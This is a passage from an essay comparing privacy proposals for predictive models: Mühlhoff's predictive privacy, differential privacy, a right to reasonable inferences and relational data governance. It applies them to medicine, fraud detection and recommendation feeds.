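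Differential privacy can also conflict with predictive privacy after a model has been trained. A differentially private model has a good chance of counting as anonymous, which would take the model itself outside the GDPR, and the company could then sell it to anyone. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls predictive and differential privacy "antagonists". He thinks that promises of anonymity encourage people to hand over sensitive data for harmful models, and he suspects that industry promotes the technique for this reason, though he gives no evidence about companies' motives. His complaint about the legal effect is fair, because a technique that protects only the people in the data can free a company from rules that might also have helped others.

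The smoking example is also an easy case for Dwork and Roth, since most smokers never get lung cancer, so the finding leaves plenty of doubt about each of them. Suppose instead that 1,960 of the 2,000 people in a segment share a secret. With ε at 0.1, the app could still report the share as about 98%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Anyone who knew that a person was in the segment could be almost certain of their secret, even though the app had met the standard. The computer scientists Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, question the assumption that learning about one person from other people's records is never a violation. Dwork and Roth's reasoning would still apply, because the secret would have come out even if the person had not taken part, but that does little to reassure them.

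### Reasonable inferences and relations between users

In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would allow some predictions and reject others. They describe inferences as "economy class" personal data, because people's rights to see, correct, delete or object to them are weaker in practice than for other data. Before making a high-risk inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

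Mühlhoff objects that an accurate prediction can still do harm, for example when an insurer refuses someone who really is likely to fall ill. This is true, but it only partly undermines the proposal, which also requires inferences to be acceptable and relevant. A reliable model that predicts a job applicant's depression could fail that test. The right would probably do little for a new user, because the order of videos on a first visit would rarely count as high-risk.

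The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen is closer to Mühlhoff. In her relational theory of data governance, published in 2021, she distinguishes a user's "vertical" relation to the company that collects their data from the "horizontal" relations among people grouped together by their data. The dieting newcomer and the 2,000 earlier users have never met, but the app connects them by putting them in the same segment. Giving each user more control, or paying them for their data, changes only their vertical relation to the company. Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate. Their decisions could restrict companies, but could also justify collecting data from people who would prefer to refuse, if the public benefit were large enough. Mühlhoff's collective rights, by contrast, are mostly ways to stop or correct a model.

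### What the proposals would forbid and what they would cost

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive privacy | Secret or unwanted predictions that could lead to unequal treatment, and models without an approved purpose | An authority, and affected groups through class actions |
| Purpose limits on models | Reusing a model or its training data for an unrelated purpose | An authority with a public register |
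| Differential privacy, if a law required it | Releasing results that depend too much on one person | An auditor who can inspect the procedure |
| Right to reasonable inferences | High-risk inferences that a company cannot justify | The person concerned, with help from regulators and courts |
| Relational data governance | Whatever uses democratic institutions reject | Those institutions |

Austrian Post's case illustrated how hard it is for individuals to enforce their rights against predictions, so Mühlhoff's preference for an authority makes sense, but regulators are already short of technical staff. The register could also grow very large, because almost any model of human behaviour has some possible high-risk use. For example, an employer might try to judge applicants with a model built to recommend videos. Differential privacy is easier to define, but an auditor cannot confirm it from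 one published figure, and somebody still has to choose ε.

Medicine would cope fairly well with most of these rules. Patients usually know about a diagnosis and want it, so it would not violate Mühlhoff's first definition. Hospitals could state "medical care" as a model's purpose, which is broad enough to allow the dementia project, but a purpose that vague may not limit anything. Differential privacy distorts results more when cases are rare. At ε = 0.1, the average error would be 10 people, which would nearly hide a pattern that appeared in 12 patients. Setting ε at 1 would reduce the average error to one person, but one person's data could then make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

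Predictive privacy is a poor fit for fraud checks. A fraudster would always object to being detected, and most honest customers do not know how a bank scores their payments. Under a literal reading of Mühlhoff's first definition, nearly every check that could lead a bank to block a payment would be a violation. Legislators would surely put fraud prevention on the list of approved purposes, but then the list, more than the definition, would determine which predictions are allowed. Under the right to reasonable inferences, a bank that explained its methods in detail would help fraudsters avoid them, so it would need a way to justify them to a regulator in private.

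Ordinary recommendations are the hardest cases to classify. A personalised feed treats people differently by design, and newcomers have not usually agreed to have their tastes predicted. If "unequal treatment" meant any difference, the first film suggestion on a new account could violate predictive privacy. If it meant a disadvantage, most film suggestions would not violate it, but an advert for diet pills aimed at people whom a model classifies as insecure about their weight would. A newcomer's first dieting video falls in between, because it is harmless to most newcomers but may start a damaging series for a few, and the app cannot yet identify those few.
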